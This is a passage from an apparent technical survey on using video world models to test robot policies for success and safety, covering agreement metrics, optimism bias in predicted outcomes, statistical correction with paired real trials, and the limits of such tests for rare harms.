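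The judge in the last step also makes mistakes. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested the vision-language model GPT-4o as a judge on videos with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of the successes in simulator videos and 81% in real-robot videos, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success. Missing a success makes a policy look worse than it is, which does little harm, but a judge that is meant to detect injuries makes a false-safe error when it misses one.

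The same group published a later version of the method as *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), and the method is now known by that name. In its released code, the judge receives only the first, middle and last frames of a 40-frame attempt. Those frames may be enough to tell whether an object has reached a plate, but not whether the arm brushed somebody's hand on the way.

### Two measures of agreement

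To check a world model, researchers run the same policies on a real robot and compare each policy's real success rate with its predicted one. The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely these pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and about 0 if the two rates are unrelated. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the order of the policies:

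$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\, w_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest difference in real success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all $n$ policies. The result is 0 if the model orders every pair correctly.

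Neither measure requires the predicted rates to be right. Suppose a world model halves every failure rate, and a developer wants to release only policies that fail less than 5% of the time:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Predicted failure rate | Predicted to meet the limit | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6% | 3% | Yes | No |
| C | 14% | 7% | No | No |
| D | 30% | 15% | No | No |

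The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, which are the best possible scores. A developer who only wants the best policy would correctly choose A, but one who relies on the predicted rates would also release B. If the model had swapped its predictions for B and C, the MMRV would be 0.04, because B and C would each have a gap of 8 percentage points and the other two policies would have none.

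If "success" only means completing the task, a policy that lifts the bag of sweets but bumps into someone along the way counts as successful. Policies can also rank differently on success than on safety. In the SafeLIBERO results, for example, AEGIS touched obstacles least often but had the lowest rate of safe success.

### Eight policies in Veo

The Gemini Robotics Team's study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, includes more than 1,600 real trials. The team trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, further on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current images and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates matching views from four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist.

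The team tested eight versions of the Gemini Robotics On-Device policy on a two-armed robot called ALOHA 2, using five tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter on the table and the wording of the instructions, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. For each combination, the video model started from the first images of the real scene and generated eight seconds of video, which people scored as a success or a failure.

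The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower. Underestimating success is a more cautious error than overestimating it, but it still means that the simulation could not be used to determine a policy's real failure rate.

The team then tested five of the policies in unfamiliar scenes. An image-editing model edited the overhead camera's photograph to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. A second version of Veo generated the other three camera views to match. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could.

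For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success rate least, the cloth more and the new objects most. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, so any conditions the model ranked in the wrong order had similar real success rates. The predicted rates were again too low. All five policies did badly with new objects, which made them harder to tell apart.

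The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana instead. Developers can use such failures to decide what training data to collect, even if the predicted success rate is inaccurate.

### Adding hazards to the scene

The Veo study used the same editing technique for red-teaming, because it can add a hazard to a scene without endangering anyone. The team wanted scenes in which safety depends on how the robot carries out the request. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

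The team generated pairs of requests and pictures and used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass. Judging what was safe had to require both the picture and the request. The situation had to be ambiguous, for example because several objects matched the request, one possible place to put an object was too close to an edge, or a person was within reach.

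In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot also behaved unsafely.

These discoveries are useful, and the laptop is a good example of a semantic hazard that a collision detector would not recognise. But the team published examples rather than a rate of violations. It confirmed some alarms, which shows that danger in a generated video can be real. To measure the false-safe rate, testers would have to rebuild scenes where the video showed safe behaviour and count how often harm follows. That check is needed because a generated video can be wrong about which objects are present. In another of the study's examples, an object appeared from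 nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. If the scissors disappeared in the same way, the video would show the laptop closing safely.

*RedVLA* (2026) tests for safety violations more systematically, but in a physics simulator. It adds hazards to ordinary scenes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and runs six VLAs in them. Its ten groups of scenarios cover harms such as damage to resources and the environment, and it scores physical safety as well as task performance. Researchers could use the same design in a world model, then run a random sample of the scenes on real robots to estimate how many violations the model missed.

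### Right order, wrong rates

Quevedo and colleagues found that a world model's errors can change direction when the policy changes. They used the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world so they knew the true success rates. Part of the world model's training data came from a VLA called OpenVLA. They tested this policy first, then versions of it with random noise added to the actions. The first row below is the average of four groups of tasks.

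| Policy | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With a lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

The model underrated the familiar policy and overrated all the noisy ones. The paper says the model preserved the ranking of the policies, which is true among the three noisy versions. But when OpenVLA is included, the model rates a policy that fails 91% of the time slightly higher than one that fails a third of the time. The exact order could be due to chance, because the noisy policies' predicted rates have standard errors of around 15 percentage points, but a test that can't separate these two policies is of little use.

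The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise says, in general terms, that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. This matters for safety because new policies most need testing. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also recommends judging a learned simulator by whether it preserves policy rankings and resists exploitation, not by visual quality alone.

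Guo and colleagues compared three publicly released VLAs on a real robot, using tasks such as folding towels, opening drawers and closing a laptop. Ctrl-World's training data contained nearly 96,000 recordings, about 19,000 of them failures. The test used a newly arranged scene with new camera positions. Ctrl-World predicted well whether a policy would follow its instruction, for example by going to the right object, but underestimated how often the policy would then complete the task. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to poor modelling of collisions, rotations and objects that slide away. Policies on the real robot also tend to try again after a failed grasp, which the generated videos did not always show.

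A model with these faults can be useful for finding policies that misunderstand instructions, but it is much less suited to predicting whether a glass will slide off the table, because that depends on contacts it models poorly.

In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 real trials with four policies and five tasks on a two-armed robot. Their video model receives the policy's internal representation of its next action rather than the robot's movements. On the three tasks they also built in a physics simulator, the correlation with real success averaged 0.94 for the video model and 0.41 for the simulator, and the MMRV was 0.04 and 0.26, respectively.

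The difference is impressive, but a correlation based on four policies is very uncertain. By the usual approximation, a value of 0.94 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 1. The test is also less independent than one that uses only the robot's movements, because the video model depends on the internal workings of the policy it evaluates.

Li and colleagues also present WorldEval as a safety detector. Their evidence is one case in which a policy suddenly raised both of the robot's arms straight up and the generated video broke up into a mosaic. They suspect that the policy's internal description of the action was too poor for the world model to use. If so, the mosaic indicates a badly trained policy rather than a dangerous action, and the video could stay clear while a robot smoothly pushed a cup of hot coffee off a table.

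Newer systems agree more closely with real trials. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 with real-robot results across tasks and environments, using an automated judge that tracks progress on the task. The correlation between the simulated and real rankings was 0.970. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven world models on eight tasks with more than 324,000 simulated attempts, and introduces a new model that beats strong competitors by 14.9% on the paper's main measure of agreement. These advances help developers choose between policies, but they leave open how far the predicted rates can be trusted, because the example of the halved failure rates would also have a correlation of 1.

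Another approach is to identify unreliable videos before counting them. *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses one model both to predict images from actions and to infer actions from images. If the actions inferred from a generated video differ from those the policy proposed, the video is probably unreliable. This check could catch a video in which the arm doesn't follow its commands, but it seems less likely to catch one in which the arm moves correctly and the scissors vanish.

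The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that such models can serve as "high-fidelity verification tools" before a robot is deployed. That is a fair summary for ranking policies on familiar tasks, but it goes too far for safety, because verification would have to cover absolute failure rates and the harms that the task score leaves out.

### Predicting failures without a rollout

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, skip the generated video altogether. Their system, RoboART, asks how strange a changed scene looks to the policy:

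1. An image-editing model changes photographs of ordinary scenes, for example by adding a person next to the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network turns each edited photograph into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far this list is from those of ordinary photographs.
3. Photographs beyond a certain distance count as anomalies. The predicted success rate is the share that are not anomalies.

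The threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary photographs exceed it, because both policies in the experiments grasped the right object about 65% of the time under normal conditions. If 90% of the photographs with a changed table height exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with twelve changes to the lighting, background, table height and surroundings. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of these changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Some of that error comes from imprecision in the real rates, since each was measured in only about 20 trials.

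Some of the weaknesses would have been hard to guess. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would sharply reduce one policy's success rate, which fell from about 65% to about 10%, and that a person standing close to the table would make almost no difference. Majumdar and colleagues then retrained this policy with about 100 extra demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt its performance most, and its success rate under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

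However, the result with the person only measures grasping. A policy that grasps just as well with someone nearby may be keeping clear of them or ignoring them, and the success rate would be the same either way. RoboART also can't detect anything that leaves the photograph unchanged, such as a heavier object or a bag with a weak seam. It is most useful for deciding, with little effort, which conditions to test in a full simulation or a real trial.

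### Correcting the simulated rate

A developer who knows that a simulator is biased can measure the bias with a small number of paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same scene once in the simulator and once in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simpler version, the corrected estimate is

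$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average of $N$ simulated outcomes $f_j$. The second is the average difference between the real outcome $Y_i$ and the simulated outcome $f_i$ over $n$ paired trials. Badithela and colleagues use the method for success scores, but it works equally well for failures if the outcome is recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

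Suppose a policy for lifting the bag of sweets fails in 12% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, it fails 9 times in reality and 6 times in the simulator. The failure rate in these pairs is therefore 18% in reality and 12% in the simulator. The correction is the difference, 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%.

The 50 real runs alone would also have given an estimate of 18%, because the simulated failure rate was the same in the 50 paired scenes as in the other 1,000. If 8 simulated runs had failed in the paired scenes, that would suggest these scenes were harder than average. The correction would then be only 2 percentage points and the estimate 14%.

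Badithela and colleagues paired real trials with trials in a physics simulator, which required a 3D model of every object. A world model avoids this requirement because it can start from a photograph of the real scene. The team names video world models as a direction for future work.

### Why more simulated runs stop helping

The uncertainty of the corrected estimate has two sources:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

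SE is the standard error, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated outcomes and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences between real and simulated outcomes. More simulated runs shrink the first term but not the second, which depends only on the paired trials.

In the bag example, assume that five of the 50 paired runs failed both times, four failed only in reality and one only in the simulator. The approximate 95% margins are then as follows, with the last row assuming the same proportions in a larger set of pairs:

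| Simulated runs | Real runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 18% ± 10.6 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 18% ± 8.8 points |
| 100,000 | 50 | 18% ± 8.6 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% ± 4.8 points |

The first 1,000 simulated runs are worth having because getting the same precision without them would take about 73 real runs. The next 99,000 add almost no precision, while another 150 real runs would nearly halve the margin of error.

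The gain also depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenes as the real robot. If only one run had failed both in the simulator and on the real robot, which is about what chance would produce, the margin with 1,000 simulated runs would be 14 points, wider than it would be without the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues used a real robot arm to test a policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, on about 120 different objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores for the same object was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the arm and in simulation, plus 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 14% narrower than with real trials alone. This reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than a quarter. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. The interval stopped shrinking after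 about 5,000 simulations, even though they ran up to 50,000.

They then dropped one of the second policy's four starting positions, and the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, so the simulator no longer helped predict real results. The dropped position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, so it had probably produced most of the agreement. More generally, a simulator's results can correlate highly with real ones because it separates very easy conditions from very hard ones, or very good policies from very bad ones, and the simulator can still be useless for the closer comparisons a developer has to make.

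The guarantee also holds only if the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes the estimate is meant to cover. Badithela and colleagues treat their real objects, about 120 of them, as an approximation of the range of objects they want to cover. For the additional simulations, they took objects from a separate library of 3D models and removed those with no counterpart among the real objects. The size of the correction can also change with the policy and the task, so a developer who retrains the policy needs new paired trials.

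### Rare harms

Paired trials can establish an average failure rate, with a margin of error, for one policy in the kind of scene the testers sampled. Running several policies through the same trials can also show whether the simulator ranks them correctly. But paired trials don't make the simulator reliable at predicting a single attempt. Badithela and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to predict the real outcome from a specific starting position, partly because a robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position.

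The correction tends to fail without warning for rare harms. If a robot crushes someone's finger in one out of 1,000 attempts and the world model never generates this accident, the 1,000 simulated runs will show no injuries, and the 50 paired runs will also show none about 95% of the time. In that case, every difference between real and simulated outcomes is zero, so the corrected estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero.

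That margin is an artefact of the approximation. Fifty real runs without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to about 6%. The methods that Badithela and colleagues use are designed to remain valid for samples this small. A developer would need about 3,000 real runs without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Simulated runs, however many, cannot replace these real runs if the simulator cannot produce the accident.

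The real runs can also injure people, so testers can't pick scenes at random for paired trials if some have a child's hand near the gripper. They can use a dummy hand, but then the correction applies to dummy hands, which don't pull away or reach for the block. The Veo study acknowledges that props can't fully represent the hazards they stand for.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the safety case for a general-purpose robot will therefore have to rely heavily on offline tests. They want researchers to combine large, imperfect simulations with a few real trials, as Badithela and colleagues do, and to grade failures by severity. Grading would help because a dropped grape and a crushed finger each count as one failure in the formulas above. But it would divide the data further, leaving the fewest examples in the most severe category.

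A world model is more useful for rare harms if developers use it to search for dangerous scenes rather than to estimate an average. If it finds 100 scenes in which the policy seems to hurt someone, testers can stage them with props and see in how many the policy really causes harm. They can then fix the problems they confirm without knowing how common such scenes are in people's homes. To find out what the search missed, they also have to stage a random sample of the hazardous scenes that the model rated as safe. If 300 of these pass without harm, the false-safe rate for such scenes is probably below 1%.

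## Measurements of where world-model predictions fail

Developers who search for dangerous scenes inside a world model find only the harms it can generate. Several benchmarks now measure which events the models get wrong. In many of these benchmarks, models show success for actions that fail in reality, an error that matters a great deal for safety.

### Faults in generated scenes and in control

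Baraldi and colleagues judge generated video by five criteria:

- Visual quality: objects have clear and correct shapes.
- Temporal consistency: nothing appears, vanishes or changes its look without cause. In one video, a blue car suddenly appeared from behind a truck.
- Physical conformity: objects move smoothly, obey gravity and react to collisions. In one video, traffic lights floated in the air.
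- Condition consistency: the video matches the instruction. One model had to take a red object out of a pot and put it on a burner, but moved only the lid.
- Traffic adherence, for driving scenes only: vehicles follow the rules of the road.

Five models generated driving scenes based on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. A sixth, This&That, generated 100 robot scenes based on recordings called Bridge-v2. Two other AI models scored the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic.

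| Model | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Condition consistency | Physical conformity | Traffic adherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Vista | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| This&That | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
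| Cosmos | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every model scores lowest, or ties its lowest score, on temporal consistency, the criterion that covers vanishing obstacles. But a developer can't tell from an average of 2.5 whether a pedestrian disappears in one video out of ten or one out of a thousand. The ranking is also rough, because some models generated much longer videos than others and received less information about the scene. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable than automated scores.

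The criteria for control are whether the system moves the right object to the right place, closes the gripper at the right position and moment, avoids collisions and, in driving, obeys traffic rules. Baraldi and colleagues give examples of driving faults, such as a car straying into the oncoming lane, but don't report how often they occur. They tested three robot systems in simulators. Octo put the object on its target in 16% of 288 tasks, and RT-1-X in 1.7% of 119. On 75 tasks with new instructions, the rates were 0% and 4%, respectively.

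The third system, RoboGen, had physical violations, such as the gripper hitting the table, in five of the 11 tasks that the researchers checked by hand (45.5%), often several times per task. Octo and RT-1-X had isolated violations in about 5% of tasks. Because only 11 RoboGen tasks were checked, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 17% to 77%.

None of these numbers measures a world model's predictions. RT-1-X and Octo are policies, and RoboGen uses a language model to write tasks and rewards, then works out the movements in a physics simulator. When RoboGen's gripper hits the table, the error is in the planned movement, and no learned model had predicted that the table would be clear.

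### Newer models on similar tests

Five of the six video models in the earlier table date from 2024. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer or larger configurations on overlapping criteria. Six receive the robot's exact commands, and six receive a written description of the action. AI judges scored the videos out of 100 and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. The *MiraBench* table shows eight of the 12 configurations. "GR1" marks versions trained further on recordings of a humanoid robot's successful attempts.

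| Model | Input | Object keeps its form | Object survives being hidden | Motion obeys physics | Ordinary task completed | Failure shown as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 21.3 | 58.7 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 43.3 | 64.0 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 38.7 | 79.0 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 53.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
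| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 30.3 | 53.7 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| WAN 2.1 14B | Text | 51.7 | 67.3 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 94.0 | 12.7 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100.0 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

The best commercial video generators now keep objects intact, and Kling had a perfect score for objects that pass behind something else. The models that take exact commands scored only 51 to 79 for such objects. A run-time filter needs a model that takes exact commands because it has to evaluate one specific movement.

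No model scored above 25.5 on the physics of motion. The software checks this by tracking objects and testing, for example, whether each bounce is lower than the last.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) found a similar divide among 14 models. Google's Veo 3.1 received the highest score for the plausibility of contact between robot and object, 0.79 out of 1, but only 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. Ctrl-World, which takes robot actions as input, scored 0.62 for contact and 0.48 for path. Veo received only a written instruction, which did not specify the exact path. Its video may therefore show a plausible grasp that differs from the one the robot is about to make.

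*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) attributes hallucinations mainly to gaps in the training data. It argues that they concentrate in rarely recorded combinations of situation and action, so developers can predict where they will occur and collect more data there. For robots, one large gap is the shortage of recorded failed actions.

### Failures shown as successes

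Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model can predict them well by learning that a gripper near a cup will soon lift the cup, whatever the gripper's exact movement. Yang and colleagues call the resulting error optimism bias and define it as the share of failing actions that the model shows as successful.

The test for this used successful movements, each changed in one of six ways: a weaker grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, an unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an approach that overshoots. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the model showed a failure. For the six models that take exact commands, this share ranged from 13% to 49%.

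Further training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo much better at ordinary tasks, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 49% to 23%. The larger DreamDojo preserved only 13% with or without this training. WAN 2.1 preserved 87%, but it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so it may have shown some of those failures only because it often fails to show success.

Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that the changed movements would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made the same kinds of changes at several strengths and ran the changed movements in a simulator. On one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, only 484 of the 1,680 failed. MiraBench may therefore count some correct predictions as optimism, particularly where the change was mild.

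The bias also appears when the failures are certain. Xu and colleagues tested a released version of Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value between 0 and 1 for how well the task will go. The model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 failed movements. Given one successful and one failed movement, it assigned the higher value to the successful one about half the time, which is no better than chance.

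Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on changed movements with known outcomes. The share of failures with a high value fell to 30%, or 38% on average over four training runs, and the model now ranked the successful movement higher 74% of the time. They also tested a real arm that had to pick up and place a cup, measuring whether predicted images of a failed attempt looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. After training on successes alone, 27 of 30 predictions looked more like a success, compared with 10 of 30 after training that included the changed movements.

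Xu and colleagues compared training on the changed movements with training on an equal number of failures that a policy had produced by itself. The average gap in predicted value between successes and failures was 0.124 with the changed movements and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. This is probably because a changed movement starts from the same situation as a success, so only the action can explain the different outcome.

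A developer could also remove the optimism by making the model always predict failure, but the predictions would then be useless. This nearly happened on another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, where the model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures but a low value to 99% of successes.

Training on successes does not always bias a world model toward predicting success. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target. These examples show that a model can generate failures, but they don't measure how often it misses them.

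Overpredicting success also distorts tests of policies. *ProWorld* (2026) compares generated and real success rates for 12 policy-task combinations. According to a line fitted to these rates, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed 18% of the time. Adding failure data to the training set reduced this to 11%, although the correlation between generated and real success rates barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95.

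Shang and colleagues ran five versions of a policy in Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and both models predicted higher success rates than a physics simulator did. Guo and colleagues, however, found that Ctrl-World underestimated success on a real robot. Guo and colleagues' training data included about 19,000 failures, which may explain part of the difference, but the robots, tasks and judges were also different. Whether a model overestimates or underestimates success may therefore depend on the setting as well as the policy.

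### The point at which a policy stops working

Developers also need to know which small changes make a working policy fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by moving, turning or resizing an object in small steps in the RoboTwin simulator. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then ran the same policies in seven world models.

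In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an increase.

The researchers selected large changes, so the models had more room to understate them than to overstate them. But when the researchers reran the simulator, the size of the change differed by no more than 2 points on average, compared with 46 to 72 points for the world models.

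The world models were also poor at reproducing how policies fail. For each policy, the researchers counted how often it chose the wrong target or order of steps, and how often it chose correctly but carried out the movement badly. The world models' rates for these two kinds of failure differed from the simulator's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for a rerun of the simulator. The models were no better at reproducing the stage of the task at which each policy tends to fail, where their correlation with the simulator was between −0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.90 for a rerun. An engineer who relied on the generated failures could easily repair the wrong part of the policy.

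Even for plain success rates, the best correlation was 0.60, far below the values above 0.9 in some comparisons with real robots. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task, three of them versions of the same policy, which is a harder test than pooling easy and hard tasks.

### Contact and the growth of errors

Contact is hard to predict from images because they do not show how hard a gripper is pressing. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks use only images, and it adds touch data. Without touch data, researchers can only measure the consequences of a wrongly predicted force, such as an object that stays still when it should have moved.

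Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, did this by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful simulated grasps, so that the gripper often pushed or tipped the object or let it slip. They then tracked points on the object and the gripper through 16 generated frames. As a baseline, they also scored a prediction that repeats the first frame. Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | Object, average | Object, last frame | Gripper, average | Gripper, last frame |
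|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.38 | 14.42 | 9.47 | 14.22 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 14.64 | 9.54 | 14.27 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 14.69 | 9.63 | 14.38 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 8.40 | 13.30 | 7.42 | 9.86 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 8.63 | 13.94 | 6.32 | 7.67 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 9.07 | 14.65 | 5.87 | 6.59 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano after failure training | 6.51 | 10.05 | 2.12 | 2.90 |

The best of the five released models predicted the object's motion only 10.4% better than a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two did worse than the baseline. Cosmos 3 Nano's average error was 38% below the baseline for the gripper but only 3% below it for the object. It predicts the gripper's path fairly well but often leaves the object near its starting position. With the bag of sweets, a video with this error would show the arm pulling hard and the bag barely moving.

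Zhao and colleagues trained Nano on simulated grasps, nearly half of which failed, and added training objectives that emphasise the area of contact. Its error for objects fell by 28%, and by 35% for objects that were not in this training. But DreamDojo became worse at predicting object motion after the same training, with an average error of 11.62. Failure data seems necessary for many models, but it does not guarantee better predictions.

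In the table, errors also grow with the length of the rollout. For objects, the error in the last frame is about one and a half times the average over all 16 frames. Part of this growth is because the object has moved further by then, which also makes the repeated first frame less accurate. Comparing Nano's forecast with the repeated frame removes that effect. Nano is 3% better on average but 2% worse in the last frame, so by then its forecast of the object is no better than assuming that nothing moves.

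This result points in the same direction as the theoretical bounds on error growth, but it can't confirm them, because the bounds concern probabilities and the benchmark measures positions. There is less evidence about longer rollouts. *WorldArena 2.0* says that earlier benchmarks rarely test whether errors accumulate when a policy trains continuously inside a world model.

### Whether better prediction improves behaviour

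A more accurate forecast is useful for safety only if it changes what the robot does. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) searched 160 benchmarks for tests of this. Forty-three are open-loop, meaning they score a prediction without any robot acting on it. Another 113 are closed-loop, meaning a policy acts, sees the result and acts again, and the benchmark counts completed tasks. Most of the closed-loop benchmarks accept any policy and don't compare policies with and without a world model.

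Only four benchmarks turn predictions into actions and score the outcome. One, *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), converts a generated video into robot movements and runs them in a simulated copy of the scene. If the gripper in the video passes through a cup, the replay is likely to fail even though the video looked successful.

Jena and colleagues want a benchmark that runs a direct policy and a world-model policy on the same tasks and reports the difference separately for each ability, such as dealing with hidden objects. They found none that does all of this, and conclude that nobody can yet say whether world models make robots better.

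*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to such a measurement. In this benchmark, a policy proposes several plans, a world model generates the result of each, and the software carries out the best one and repeats the process. All tasks are simulated.

| Task and starting policy | Success without a world model | Best success with one |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object, vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
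| Finding the place shown in a photograph, vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handling objects, vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Handling objects, weaker 3D policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

World models helped with recognition and navigation, where the main task is to predict a new view. When the stronger policy handled objects, the gain was two percentage points, or four extra successes in 200 attempts. Several world models that had no further training on robot data slightly reduced the success rate. The weaker policy gained much more, perhaps because it proposed more bad plans that a rough forecast could rule out.

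Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to follow commands mattered more than how its video looked. In the recognition task, raising the average number of forecasts per attempt from 3 to 11 increased one model's success rate from 53% to 61%. Searching more plans can therefore help, at least when the forecasts concern views rather than contact.

In *WorldArena*, Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings but only 0.36 with success at planning robot actions. They tested only six models as planners, so the second figure is very uncertain. The planners more clearly performed worse than an ordinary VLA. On two simulated tasks, they succeeded in 1% to 20% and 19% to 35% of attempts, while the VLA succeeded in 77% and 66%.

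All these results measure task completion, not collisions or injuries, so they don't show whether better prediction makes a robot safer. The closest evidence is Li's humanoid trial, in which adding a world model to the filter hardly changed the number of collisions.

### Confident predictions that certify unsafe actions

In a predictive safety illusion, a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified as safe. A model trained on too few examples of failure can produce this illusion even without the deliberate corruption of inputs or data that Liu and colleagues describe.

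The results of Xu and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose a developer uses the released Cosmos Policy model as a checker on the LIBERO-Goal tasks and approves every movement with a predicted value above 0.5. Xu and colleagues do not treat that value as a calibrated probability, but a developer might. Of 100 proposed movements, 90 would succeed and 10 would fail. The checker would approve about 63 of the good movements and 8 of the bad ones. It would refuse about 27 good movements, and 11% of the movements it certified would fail, compared with 10% without any check.

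Generated video can make this worse because, as Liu and colleagues warn, people may trust a picture of the future too much. A clip of a cup arriving safely on a shelf is persuasive even if the model would have generated much the same clip for a grip too weak to hold the cup.

If the same checker used the version that Xu and colleagues trained on changed movements, it would approve about 56 good movements and 3 bad ones. About 5% of the approved movements would fail, half the rate without a check, but the checker would also reject 34 of the 90 movements that would have worked.

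## Industry reports on testing, incident analysis and safety cases

Several companies use world models to test the software that controls their robots and self-driving cars. They publish many generated videos but little about how often the models are wrong, so their reports are better evidence of how companies use world models than of how well the models work for this purpose. However, companies with vehicles on public roads learn about hazards that their tests missed and that laboratory experiments rarely reveal.

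### Generating scenes that are too rare to wait for

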